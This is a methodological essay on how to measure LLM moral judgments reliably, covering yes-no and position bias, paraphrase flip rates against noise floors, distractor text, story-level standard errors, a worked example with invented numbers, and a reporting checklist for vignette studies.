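The two Claude models had a large bias with either pair of questions. But most of Luna's verdict attachment disappeared, leaving an amount too small to distinguish from zero, and a yes-no bias appeared in its place. Chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain this, because Luna's average stance barely changed when Huang repeated identical prompts. The +0.42 therefore measures how Luna answers one pair of questions in one format, not a general tendency to affirm. One possible reason is that "oppose" is easy to affirm in a dilemma, since a model might support a course of action overall and still say that it opposes the harm involved.

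The small number of stories also limits the findings. More calls make each story's result more precise but don't add stories, and Luna's attachment of 0.42 has an interval from 0.27 to 0.58 despite the size of the study. The models may have seen these dilemmas in training, since nearly all the texts come from earlier research. Prior exposure is less of a problem here than in a comparison with people, because each model answers the same story in every form. Haiku's word bias was also at least as large on the ten additional dilemmas, half of which were new.

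### Using both directions in a vignette study

"Permissible" and "impermissible" are a better pair than "approve" and "oppose" for most vignette studies, because they leave no neutral position between them. But a model may handle the negative prefix badly, so the pilot items with obvious answers should include some questions that use "impermissible", such as whether it is impermissible to return a lost wallet.

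Each version of Ruta's story then needs four forms, with both questions asked once with "yes" first and once with "no" first. If the answers are letters, the researcher also has to switch which letter means "yes", for a total of eight forms. As with position bias, a simple average over the forms shrinks real preferences, and averaging log-odds avoids this if the biases add on that scale. In the earlier table, the two rates for a stance of 0.4 were 73% and 95%. Their simple average is 84%, while averaging their log-odds gives 88%, the rate the model would have had without the bias. The factor effect is 34 points with the simple average and 38 points, its true value, with the log-odds average.

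Researchers with access to token probabilities can also adjust the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly. *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2025), which Huang cites, corrects a preference for one of the two words this way. Adjusting for the words alone would not remove position bias or verdict attachment, so it doesn't replace asking the question both ways.

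An evaluation should report the bias b for each version of the story, beside the factor effect. If b is −0.10 when Tomas's embarrassment is a side effect and −0.50 when it is the means, the model may be less certain about the means version or find it harder to follow. Free answers to a random sample of the stories can help distinguish these explanations, because they often include the model's reasons.

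## Checking that the verdict survives rewording of the story

Ruta's story could be told in many ways without changing what she does or why. A study normally uses only one wording, so the factor effect it measures may depend on that wording. To test this, researchers edit the story, ask for the verdict again and count how often it changes. This flip rate is informative only if the edit leaves the moral facts unchanged and the researchers know how often the verdict changes when the story is not edited.

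### Making and checking the edits

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva of Berkeley took 2,939 posts from r/AmITheAsshole from early 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not one of the models tested, edited each post in eleven ways.

| Family | Edits |
|---|---|
| Surface | Remove a background sentence; change a trivial detail, such as the weather; add an irrelevant sentence |
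| Point of view | Retell in the first person without the forum's language; retell in the third person, about "the main person" |
| Persuasion | The narrator admits guilt, admits a habit of such behavior, or reports that friends blame them; the narrator claims innocence, reports friends' support, or says the other person often acts this way |

The prompts for the surface edits kept the changes small. For example, a deletion could remove at most about 10% of the text, and an added sentence could have at most 20 tokens.

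Two reviewers then checked 100 edits, and both judged that every edit preserved the core conflict. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because they rarely agreed on which edits had introduced unintended changes. One reviewer flagged 19 edits and the other flagged 8, and they gave the same answer for 75 of the 100, which implies that only one edit was flagged by both.

Such a check can miss a relevant change, as one of the paper's own examples shows. A "surface" edit removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a dispute about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. But a reader could reasonably use those facts to judge how hurtful a remark was. Reviewers should therefore list every difference between the two versions before being asked whether the edit is acceptable. Other readers can each see just one version and answer factual questions about it,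 as with the means and side-effect versions of Ruta's story.

Smaller edits are easier to check. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) divided each of 50 clinical dilemmas into a fixed frame and the phrases that expressed a value, such as a patient's wishes. They reworded one phrase at a time, changing between 20% and 100% of its words. They also reversed the meaning of each phrase, so that a patient who preferred one treatment now preferred the other. If reversing a phrase had left the recommendations unchanged, stability under rewording would have meant little.

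### Reading a flip rate against the noise floor

The noise floor is the rate at which a model's verdict changes when the same prompt is repeated. It varies widely between models. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, the GPT model changed its answers on repeated prompts far more often than the two Claude models did.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher rewords 200 stories and finds a 10% flip rate for each of two models. The researcher also repeats the 200 original prompts to measure each model's noise floor, which is how often its verdict changes without any rewording.

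| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate after rewording | 10% | 10% |
| Noise floor | 2% | 9% |
| Difference | 8 points | 1 point |
| Approximate standard error of the difference | 2.3 points | 2.9 points |

Rewording clearly affects model A. The data show no sign of an effect for model B, but they don't rule out an effect of several points. Reporting only the two flip rates would make the models look equally sensitive to rewording.

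The effect of flipped verdicts on the approval rate also depends on their direction. If rewording flips 20 of 200 verdicts, the rate stays the same when ten change from "permissible" to "impermissible" and ten change back the other way, but it moves by 10 points when all 20 change in the same direction. That shift could also change a factor's measured effect if the wording differs between the two versions of the story.

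### What the eleven edits did

GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged the Reddit stories. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed. Each model judged every original three times and every edited version once, which gave 129,156 judgments of edited stories. A verdict on an edited story counted as flipped if it differed from the most common of the model's three verdicts on the original.

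| Model | Surface | Point of view | Persuasion | Reported noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface edits had largely no more effect than noise, because the 7.5% flip rate lies within the range of the models' self-disagreement, 4% to 13%. But the two rates measure different things. Self-disagreement is the share of stories on which the three original verdicts were not all the same, while a flip is a new verdict that differs from the majority of those three. If a model gives one verdict 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its three verdicts will fail to match 27% of the time, but a fourth will differ from their majority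 only 12% of the time.

When a model's answers are split between two verdicts, the noise floor comparable to the flip rate is between one third and two thirds of the reported floor. For GPT-4.1 that is 1.3% to 2.6%, well below its surface flip rate of 7.3%, so the surface edits probably did change some of its verdicts. For DeepSeek it is 4.5% to 8.9%, so noise could explain its entire surface flip rate of 8.2%.

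The point-of-view edits flipped 24.3% of verdicts, far above any of the floors. The change of narrator can't explain all of these flips. The original posts were already in the first person, and the first-person edit, which kept the narrator but removed the forum's language, still flipped 21.3% of verdicts. The third-person edit flipped 27.3%, only 6 points more.

Much of the effect may therefore come from the prompt, which also changed in both edits. The prompt for the original posts included the forum's name and the question of whether the poster was "the asshole". The prompt for the first-person edits included a request for a judgment and labels such as "At_Fault". Someone can be at fault for a small mistake without being an asshole. Asking about the original posts with the new labels would show how much of the 24.3% comes from the prompt and how much from the retelling.

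The persuasion edits had smaller effects, and not always in the intended direction. Reporting that friends blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Adding a claim of innocence also raised it, by 1.9 points. In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious. When the edit replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him.

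The study also varied the instructions on a sample of 1,200 original and edited texts. One prompt asked for the explanation before the verdict, another moved the instructions to the system prompt, and a third gave the story without instructions. All three produced the same verdict for only 35.7% of model and story pairs. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the prompt without instructions, because the three prompts with instructions, including the original one, agreed on 59% to 68% of stories, depending on the model. Without instructions, the models wrote free-form advice, which GPT-4.1-mini sorted into the five verdicts. Its labels matched those of two human raters only 48% and 56% of the time, so some of the apparent changes in verdict are probably sorting errors.

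The instruction test included a larger share of cases with unstable verdicts than the full set did, so these results don't establish the paper's conclusion that instructions matter more than the way a story is told. The sample for the instruction test contained equal numbers of cases with each of four verdicts. In the full set, 56% of the original verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were by far the most stable.

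### Which stories are unstable

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured how undecided a model was about a story by collecting 15 verdicts on each of 200 unedited stories. If p_k is the share of answers that give verdict k, and there are K possible verdicts, the normalized entropy is

NE = −(1/log K) × Σ p_k log p_k.

A verdict that never occurs adds nothing to the sum. With K = 5, the measure is 0 when all 15 answers match, 0.15 when one differs, 0.43 when they split eight to seven, and 1 when each verdict appears three times. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043, Claude 0.055, Qwen 0.093 and DeepSeek 0.157.

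Verdicts flipped more often after an edit when the story had high entropy. In the fitted curves, the flip rate rose from 15–25% at an entropy of about 0.05 to 35–55% at 0.4. The paper's explanation is that edits tip the verdict in ambiguous cases. But each flip was measured against a single earlier verdict, and at an entropy of 0.4, two answers to the same unedited prompt would differ about 34–45% of the time. Most of the flips in the least stable stories could therefore be noise.

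Token probabilities provide cleaner evidence because they don't depend on which answer the model samples. Shaw and colleagues used them to measure how unrelated text placed before a scenario affects the model's choice. GPT-4.1's probability of choosing an action moved by 10 to 11 percentage points on average in ambiguous scenarios and by at most 1.4 points in clear-cut ones. Like yes-no bias, unrelated text has more effect when a model is nearly undecided.

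The stories on which a model's answers vary may not be the ones that divide people. Chandak and colleagues gave their 50 dilemmas to 25 physicians and to 12 models, ten times each. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Yet 11 of the 12 models had a median entropy of zero, and a model's variability was almost unrelated to the physicians' disagreement (the correlation averaged −0.005). To avoid unstable stories, researchers therefore have to measure each model's entropy rather than rely on human disagreement.

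### Putting unrelated text before the story

Shaw and colleagues assembled 60 "moral distractors" (30 short texts and 30 images), divided equally among pleasant, neutral and unpleasant content. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from ordinary duties. The table shows the effect of the unpleasant texts. The clear-cut scenarios come from MoralChoice. The last two columns cover 500 everyday situations from the Norm Bank collection, which the models could rate as good, acceptable or wrong.

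| Model | Right action in clear-cut scenarios, no added text | With unpleasant text | "Wrong" in Norm Bank, no added text | With unpleasant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 98.6% | 55.0% | 86.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.5% | 95.5% | 51.3% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 66.0% | 44.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.3% | 95.4% | 56.2% | 80.7% |

In the clear-cut scenarios, only Llama's choices changed much. The Norm Bank results are more worrying because GPT-4.1 became much more likely to call other people's behavior wrong. A neutral text raised that rate only to 61.2%, so most of the change came from the unpleasant content. But in the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, neutral texts moved GPT-4.1's choices almost as much as unpleasant ones (10.2 points versus 11.4).

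Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce the effect, and increased it for Gemma and Llama. Turning on reasoning made no substantial difference for Qwen3-4B. One of its reasoning traces connected the distractor to the dilemma by suggesting that an earlier bad experience with a roommate might have put the user in a bad mood.

The MoralChoice prompts described an experience that "you" had, continued with "Later," and the scenario, and then asked what "you" would do. A model that treats all this as one story has some reason to let the experience affect its prediction. An experience that happened to an unrelated person would be a fairer distractor.

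*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* used clutter that included the same 30 texts, and this clutter hardly changed the content of newer models' feature lists. The two results are compatible because a model can notice the same features in both versions and weigh them differently. The newer study also reduced noise by combining three answers to each version before comparing them. A user normally sees one answer.

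### Paraphrasing the whole story

Recent models have done well on paraphrase tests with ordinary vignettes. When Chandak and colleagues reworded their clinical dilemmas, the average flip rate for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 9% however many words changed, compared with a noise floor of 3% when the wording was simply repeated. Reversing the meaning of a phrase produced far more flips. The difference between paraphrases and repeats was not statistically significant, but the test compared ranks and most cases hardly ever flip, so it could have missed an effect confined to a few cases.

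*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models with reasoning off or at minimum ("instant") and with light reasoning on ("thinking"). The test included ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios.

| Model | Same verdict, instant | Same verdict, thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
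| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Madur rejects the hypothesis that rewording produces a meaningful number of flips, but ten pairs are too few to support that conclusion. Even zero flips in ten pairs is compatible with a true flip rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Thinking added one flip for each of two models, which could easily be chance. The amount of thinking also differed greatly between models, as Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per answer and Qwen used 2,639.

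Reasoning also made little difference when Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the instructions instead of the story. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under three structured prompts for 69.2% of texts with extended thinking and 67.8% without. DeepSeek's reasoning model did so for 61.3% of texts, and its standard model for 58.6%.

Results for models acting as agents are much less reassuring. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* gave nine models three workplace dilemmas, such as whether to stop a chemical spill without the required approval. It used five full paraphrases of each dilemma at five levels of severity and ran each version 100 times. At one severity level, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of taking the action differed by 99 percentage points between paraphrases. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one case. Sampling noise would rarely separate the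 highest and lowest of five rates by more than about 23 points, so chance can't explain gaps this large.

These figures are the worst gaps, not averages, and come from only three dilemmas. The paraphrases also reworded the whole scenario, whereas Chandak and colleagues changed one phrase at a time. Rewording an employer's instruction might make it sound more or less binding, so these paraphrases need especially careful checking.

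The study removes sampling noise by subtracting its variance from the observed variance, as in the earlier calculation for personas. Suppose five wordings of Ruta's story, each run 100 times, produce approval rates of 0.50, 0.62, 0.55, 0.71 and 0.57. Their mean is 0.59 and their variance is 0.0064. Sampling alone would produce a variance of about 0.59 × 0.41/100 = 0.0024. The remaining variance is 0.0040, so the effect of wording has a standard deviation of √0.0040, or about 6 percentage points.

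### Deciding which edits should matter

Researchers disagree about which edits a model should ignore. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as morally irrelevant is subjective and depends on context. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that changing the point of view can change how responsible a character seems or how clear their intentions are.

Changing the narrator can also change what a reader has reason to believe. If a third-person narrator states that only Tomas's embarrassment will persuade the rowers, it is a fact of the story, but if Ruta says it, it is her opinion, and she has a motive to believe it. A reader who trusts her less may reasonably reach a different verdict, so a change in the model's verdict isn't always an error.

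Some changes of perspective also change the task. *ABHBench* (2026) addressed models as an android that had to make a decision, then rewrote the prompts in the third person so that the models judged the android's choice as observers. The models' decisions changed, but thinking that someone else should act is different from choosing to act oneself, and a person might also answer the two questions differently.

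A researcher can avoid arguing about each changed verdict afterwards by sorting the edits before testing any model. A panel of, say, 20 people compares the original story with the edited version and lists the differences. Each person then says whether a sensible reader could cite any of those differences to defend a different verdict, and in which direction the verdict would change.

If no more than two panelists say yes, the edit is neutral, and flips above the noise floor count as errors. If at least 16 say yes and agree on the direction, the edit is relevant, and the verdict should move that way or at least not move the other way. Anything in between is contested, and the researcher reports those flips separately without calling them errors. The exact thresholds matter less than fixing them in advance. For Ruta's story, the panel might sort the edits like this:

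| Edit | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The club dinner becomes a club lunch | Neutral | Nothing about the act or the harm changes |
| An unrelated person smells something foul before the story begins | Neutral | It has no connection with Ruta or Tomas |
| Ruta has embarrassed Tomas in public before | Relevant, against Ruta | It suggests a habit or a grudge |
| The sentence about unchecked boats disappears | Relevant, against Ruta | It removes her reason for reading out the log |
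| Ruta tells the story herself | Contested | Readers may doubt her account |

For contested edits, it also helps to have people judge the versions, with each person seeing only one. If changing the narrator shifts people's approval by 5 points and a model's by 25, readers' ordinary doubts about Ruta are unlikely to explain the model's whole shift. The human figure isn't a standard of correctness, because irrelevant details can sway people too.

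In a study of factor effects, the researcher should apply each neutral or contested edit to both versions of the minimal pair. If having Ruta narrate lowers approval equally in both, the dispute over the narrator matters only for the level of approval. If it lowers approval by 15 points in the means version and 2 in the side-effect version, the factor effect depends on who tells the story, and the study should report a separate effect for each narrator.

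## A complete design worked through with numbers

One experiment can include the checks on format, wording and noise. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's answers are less approving of an action when the harm is a means to the good outcome than when it is a side effect. The data in this example are invented.

### The plan

The researcher writes 40 new minimal pairs like Ruta's and has people confirm that each pair differs only in the role of the harm. The prompts ask for the model's own judgment and assign no persona. Each of the 80 stories appears in every combination of these features:

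| Feature | Versions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Is it permissible?" or "Is it impermissible?" | 2 |
| Labels | K means yes and T means no, or the reverse | 2 |
| Order | The line for "yes" comes first or second | 2 |
| Telling | Three paraphrases, with the same edits in both stories of a pair | 3 |
| Repeats | The identical prompt, five times | 5 |

The design requires 80 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 9,600 calls. The three two-level features form eight format cells, which also balance out verdict attachment, the pull toward the affirmative answer. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) recommends this kind of crossing because it separates the effect under study from irrelevant effects of the prompt.

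Every call starts a new conversation, and the calls go out in random order to guard against changes in the model. The temperature stays at its usual setting. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering it to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers with a single token, which is "permissible" on 60% of calls for one story and 55% for the other. At temperature zero, both rates would be 100%, hiding the difference. If the rates were 52% and 48%, they would become 100% and 0%, greatly exaggerating it.

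### The effect in each format

Approval in the table below means answering "yes" to "permissible" or "no" to "impermissible". The last column shows how many percentage points approval falls when the harm becomes the means.

| Question | "Yes" line | Letter for "yes" | Side effect | Means | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissible | First | K | 76% | 55% | 21 |
| Permissible | First | T | 63% | 45% | 18 |
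| Permissible | Second | K | 70% | 55% | 15 |
| Permissible | Second | T | 56% | 44% | 12 |
| Impermissible | First | K | 49% | 40% | 9 |
| Impermissible | First | T | 59% | 53% | 6 |
| Impermissible | Second | K | 49% | 46% | 3 |
| Impermissible | Second | T | 58% | 62% | −4 |
| Average | | | 60% | 50% | 10 |

A researcher who used only one prompt could have reported an estimate anywhere from −4 to 21 points, and it might have looked quite precise. If the researcher treated the 1,200 calls in a cell as independent, the first format would give an interval of 16 to 26 points and the last one −10 to 2. If one team used the first format and another used the last, they would disagree about whether the distinction affects the model's answers at all, and neither could find the reason in its own data.

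Some formats shift all the answers but change the factor effect only a little. This model is biased toward answering K, so giving "yes" the letter T instead, as in the second row, lowers approval by 13 points for the side-effect stories and 10 for the means stories. The factor effect only drops from 21 to 18.

Other formats change the factor effect itself. The third and eighth rows have nearly the same average approval (62.5% and 60%), but their effects are 15 and −4 points. A researcher who checked only the overall approval rate would conclude that the two formats were interchangeable. Repeating the comparison in log-odds would correct for shrinkage near 0% or 100%, but it can't change the sign of the effect.

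*AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of how models handle African-language content, found a real case of this outside ethics. It measured how much more often models chose a particular answer when the prompt asserted it. Telling models to verify independently made them choose that answer less often on average, but raised the effect of assertion from 20.5 to 40.2 points. A seemingly harmless safeguard can therefore change the result under study.

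### Why the story is the unit of evidence

The 9,600 calls are not 9,600 separate pieces of evidence about means and side effects, because all the calls about Ruta share whatever is peculiar to her story. To see how much this matters, match each means call with the side-effect call in the same format, telling and repeat. This gives 4,800 differences, 120 from each pair of stories. A formula from survey sampling, which *GYROval* applies to model evaluations, converts them into an equivalent number of independent differences:

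4,800 / (1 + ρ(120 − 1)).

Here ρ is the correlation between two differences from the same pair. If the model always gives the same answer to a story, ρ is 1 and the result is 4,800/120 = 40. The researcher then learns no more from the 9,600 calls than from one call for each of the 80 stories. With ρ = 0.5 the result is 79, and with ρ = 0.07 it is about 510. High values of ρ are realistic for some models. Most of the models Chandak and colleagues tested gave the same answer on all ten repeats for at least half of the dilemmas.

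The researcher can avoid estimating ρ by averaging all the calls about each pair into one factor effect, which leaves 40 numbers. If their standard deviation is 20 points, the standard error of their average is 20/√40 = 3.2, and the 95% interval runs from 3.6 to 16.4. Treating every call as independent would give a standard error of 1.0 and an interval from 8 to 12.

The average is 10 either way, so the mistake is hard to notice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that counting every response in its data separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold. Miller found that on real benchmarks with related questions, the correct standard error could be three times the naive one.

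The mistake can also produce a false effect. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, asked models to play shoppers and say whether they would buy what a customer described. They split 50 paraphrases of a wish to buy sneakers into two halves and tested whether the shoppers preferred one half to the other. Both halves expressed the same wish, so a sound test should have reported a preference about 5% of the time. In some designs, two standard tests reported one more than 80% of the time. The tests treated the shoppers as independent, but all the shoppers had read the same phrases, so an odd phrase shifted many of their answers together.

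Moral psychologists made a related mistake with human participants. In 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues reported that people took longer to approve of "personal" harms, such as pushing someone off a footbridge, than to disapprove of them. McGuire and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that several items had produced the difference. These items described harms with no compelling justification, which people quickly rejected. The effect did not appear among the genuine dilemmas. In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (2009), Greene accepted the correction but defended his wider theory on other evidence. Recruiting more participants would not have helped, because they would have read the same items.

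Forty is still a small number. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual intervals, which assume that averages follow a bell curve, are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred items. The researcher can avoid that assumption by adapting a test from Helm and Priebe. If the role of the harm makes no difference, the labels "means" and "side effect" are interchangeable within each pair. A program can swap the labels in a random subset of pairs, recompute the average, and repeat both steps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these averages that lie at least 10 points from zero. To get an interval, the researcher can resample whole pairs, as software such as *evalci* (2026) does with whole test items.

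### Does the effect survive?

Before querying the model, the researcher should decide what would count as the effect surviving. A reasonable rule requires that the average effect over all formats differ from zero with the story pair as the unit of analysis, that the effect point the same way in both versions of every format feature, and that it not depend on a handful of stories.

The invented result passes the first part because its interval is 3.6 to 16.4. For the second part, the researcher splits the eight cells in half by each feature in turn and calculates the difference between the halves for each of the 40 pairs. The intervals come from these differences, which again have a standard deviation of 20 points.

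| Halves compared | Effect in each half | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Permissible" and "impermissible" | 16.5 and 3.5 | 13 | 7 to 19 |
| "Yes" first and "yes" second | 13.5 and 6.5 | 7 | 1 to 13 |
| K for "yes" and T for "yes" | 12 and 8 | 4 | −2 to 10 |

All six halves show a fall in approval, so the effect also passes the second part, but only just. The direction of the question clearly changes the size of the effect. The order of the lines may also matter, but the interval for that difference barely excludes zero and would include it after a correction for testing three features. The −4 in the last format isn't good evidence of a reversal. If the pairs' effects within that format have a standard deviation of 28 points, its interval is −13 to 5, and the lowest of eight results is likely to be low partly by chance.

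The model may sometimes misread "impermissible". By the 1 − 2τ rule for swapped answers, it would have to misread the word on 39% of calls to shrink 16.5 points to 3.5. Pilot items with obvious answers would reveal an error rate that high. If the model handles those items well, the researcher should collect free-form answers to the same stories and check which question's answers they match more closely.

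The third part requires looking at the 40 effects one by one. Three pairs with an effect of 90 points and 37 pairs that average 3.5 would also give a mean of 10. If the researcher finds something like this, the three stories need rereading, since they may contain an unintended difference. If the effects are spread more evenly, the study supports the claim that this model approves less of harm as a means, averaged over these formats. It doesn't support a claim that the distinction has a fixed effect of 10 points, because that figure depends on asking both questions equally often. Using "permissible" for three quarters of the calls would have raised it to about 13.

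### What to cut on a smaller budget

Repeats should go first. Each story receives 120 calls, so with approval rates of 60% and 50%, random variation between calls contributes a variance of at most

0.60 × 0.40/120 + 0.50 × 0.50/120 = 0.0041

to a pair's effect. In squared percentage points that is 41, out of an observed variance of 20² = 400. The rest comes mainly from differences between the stories, which repeats can't reduce. With one repeat instead of five, the 41 becomes 205 and the total 564, so the standard error rises from 3.2 to at most √(564/40) = 3.8. Cutting the pairs from 40 to 8 saves just as many calls but raises the standard error to 7.1.

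Helm and Priebe reached a similar conclusion from their shopping data. With Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model and ten simulated shoppers, a design with five paraphrases and five repeats had a 47% chance of detecting that the shoppers preferred one product to another. Four times as many repeats raised that chance to 52%, while four times as many paraphrases raised it to 85%.

I would make the cuts in this order:

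| Cut | Calls left | What goes untested |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, from five to one | 1,920 | The noise floor |
| Tellings, from three to one | 640 | Whether the effect depends on how each story is told |
| Format cells, from eight to four | 320 | Whether one format feature matters only in combination with another |

Recovering the noise floor takes only 80 calls, by repeating 20 of the stories four more times in one format. The tellings can be cut before the formats because a quirk of wording usually affects only one story and averages out over 40 pairs, while a format bias affects every story.

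The four remaining cells must still include each question, order and letter twice. The first, fourth, sixth and seventh rows of the earlier table do this, and their effects (21, 12, 6 and 3) average 10.5, close to the full result. Keeping the four "permissible" cells instead would take the same number of runs but give 16.5. The number of pairs should be reduced last.

### A recent study against the checklist

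The transitivity test by Wasson and colleagues, from November 2026, is a good comparison for this design because it varied option order and its data are published. Choices are transitive when they fit a ranking, so a model that judges A worse than B and B worse than C should also judge A worse than C. The study used six sets of vignettes, two option orders and five models, which gave 60 groups of 21 choices between violations of seven moral principles.

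| Feature | What the study did |
|---|---|
| Order | Showed every comparison both ways round |
| Labels | Always put "Situation 1" first |
| Question | Always asked which was "morally worse" |
| Wording | Used one prompt and one telling of each vignette |
| Repeats | Read token probabilities, so needed none |
| Non-answers | Checked that "1" and "2" took at least 98% of the probability on average |
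| Stories | Used vignettes published in 2015, one per principle in each set |
| Records | Gave the query dates and released the code and raw probabilities |

In 36 of the 60 groups, the choices fitted a single ranking at least weakly, meaning the model favored the higher-ranked violation with a probability of at least 50% in every comparison. Only 8 groups met a stricter 90% standard. Pooling each model's 12 groups produced an orderly ranking for four of the five models, from physical harm down to disloyalty. Wasson and colleagues call this ranking an artifact of averaging.

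The finding that order changes the rankings is secure because the study varied order deliberately, but the study did not separate the effect of position from that of label. For Llama 4 and Gemini in the fifth set, and for Grok in the first, 20 of the 21 comparisons reversed when the order changed. Taken at face value, these results mean that each model chose the same number in those 20 comparisons even though the vignettes had swapped places. A strong position effect could cause this, but so could a failure to convert the reversed answers back to the right vignettes. Anyone can check this in the released data.

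The conclusion about averaging is less secure. The study tested each order alone and then averaged over orders and vignettes together. It never averaged just the two orders within a set, the usual correction for position bias. Position bias can make a consistent ranking look inconsistent. Suppose a model rates C worse than B and B worse than A, each by 0.7 in log-odds, and also has a bias of 1 toward whichever option comes first. In the original order, A comes before B and C, and B comes before C.

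| Judgment | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worse than B | 57% | 15% | 36% |
| B is worse than C | 57% | 15% | 36% |
| A is worse than C | 40% | 8% | 24% |

In the original order, the model's judgments seem circular: A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. Averaging the two orders recovers its real ranking of C, B, A. Some of the 24 groups that failed the weak test may have failed for this reason. This justifies averaging over the two orders, but not over different vignettes. Testing the 30 sets with only the two orders averaged would show how much each kind of averaging contributed.

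The ranking of the principles depends most on what the study did not vary. Each principle had only one vignette per set, and the vignettes weren't equally serious. In the first set, people had rated a boy's traps for stray cats at 3.6 out of 5 for wrongness and an ambassador's jokes about Americans at 2.8. Violations of physical care had higher ratings than violations of loyalty in all six sets, as Wasson and colleagues acknowledge. A model could therefore produce the pooled ranking by judging how bad each act was, without giving any weight to the principles themselves.

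The choice of public vignettes probably matters less here. Memorized ratings would help a model rank the violations consistently, so they don't explain the failures. The results cover only answers that the models gave without reasoning first.

### What a study should report

In *GUIDE-LLM*, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) offer a checklist of 14 core items for behavioral studies that use language models. It covers the exact model version, date of access, settings, prompts and treatment of unusable replies. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) includes a completed copy, about a page long, which acknowledges, for example, that a provider may change the model behind a given name.

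The checklist is about disclosure, so it doesn't guarantee a sound design. A researcher who used only the first format above and found an effect of 21 points could complete every core item honestly. The risk that test items were in the training data is an optional item. A vignette study should therefore report:

- every prompt word for word, including any system prompt and any versions the researcher tried and dropped
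- the exact model version, its settings, and the dates of the first and last calls
- the number of non-answers for each version of the story and each format, with the rules for sorting replies
- the number of stories, and an interval that treats the story or pair as the unit
- the factor effect in every format, beside the flip rate and the noise floor
- a preregistration, which is a dated plan filed before data collection, with the main comparison, the rule for survival and any later departures

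When prompts need testing first, Lin suggests preregistering twice, once before developing and checking the materials and again before the main experiment.

### Warning signs in a published paper

A reader who has only the paper can still look for signs of trouble:

- The number of calls is prominent and the number of stories is hard to find.
- The interval is too narrow for the number of stories. With 40 pairs, an interval of ±2 points implies that the pairs' effects have a standard deviation of only about 6 points, which would be surprising for stories about different people and different harms.
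- There is one prompt, or the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose it.
- The paper describes the option order as random but gives no count of how often each feature appeared in each position.
- The results contain only an average over formats.
- A forced-choice study of hard dilemmas doesn't mention non-answers.
- The evidence of reliability is that the model repeated its answers, or that the temperature was zero. Neither tests the wording or the format.
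- The stories and the human ratings were public before the model's training ended.
- The conclusion is about language models in general, but the data come from one or two. In the shopping study, two models of the same size from different developers preferred opposite products.

Several of these signs are common. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 24 didn't address how a scenario's presentation affects the answers, and 66 used a fixed set of test cases. A missing detail doesn't prove that a result is wrong. If the raw answers are public, a reader can average them by story and then by format, and check whether the effect remains.
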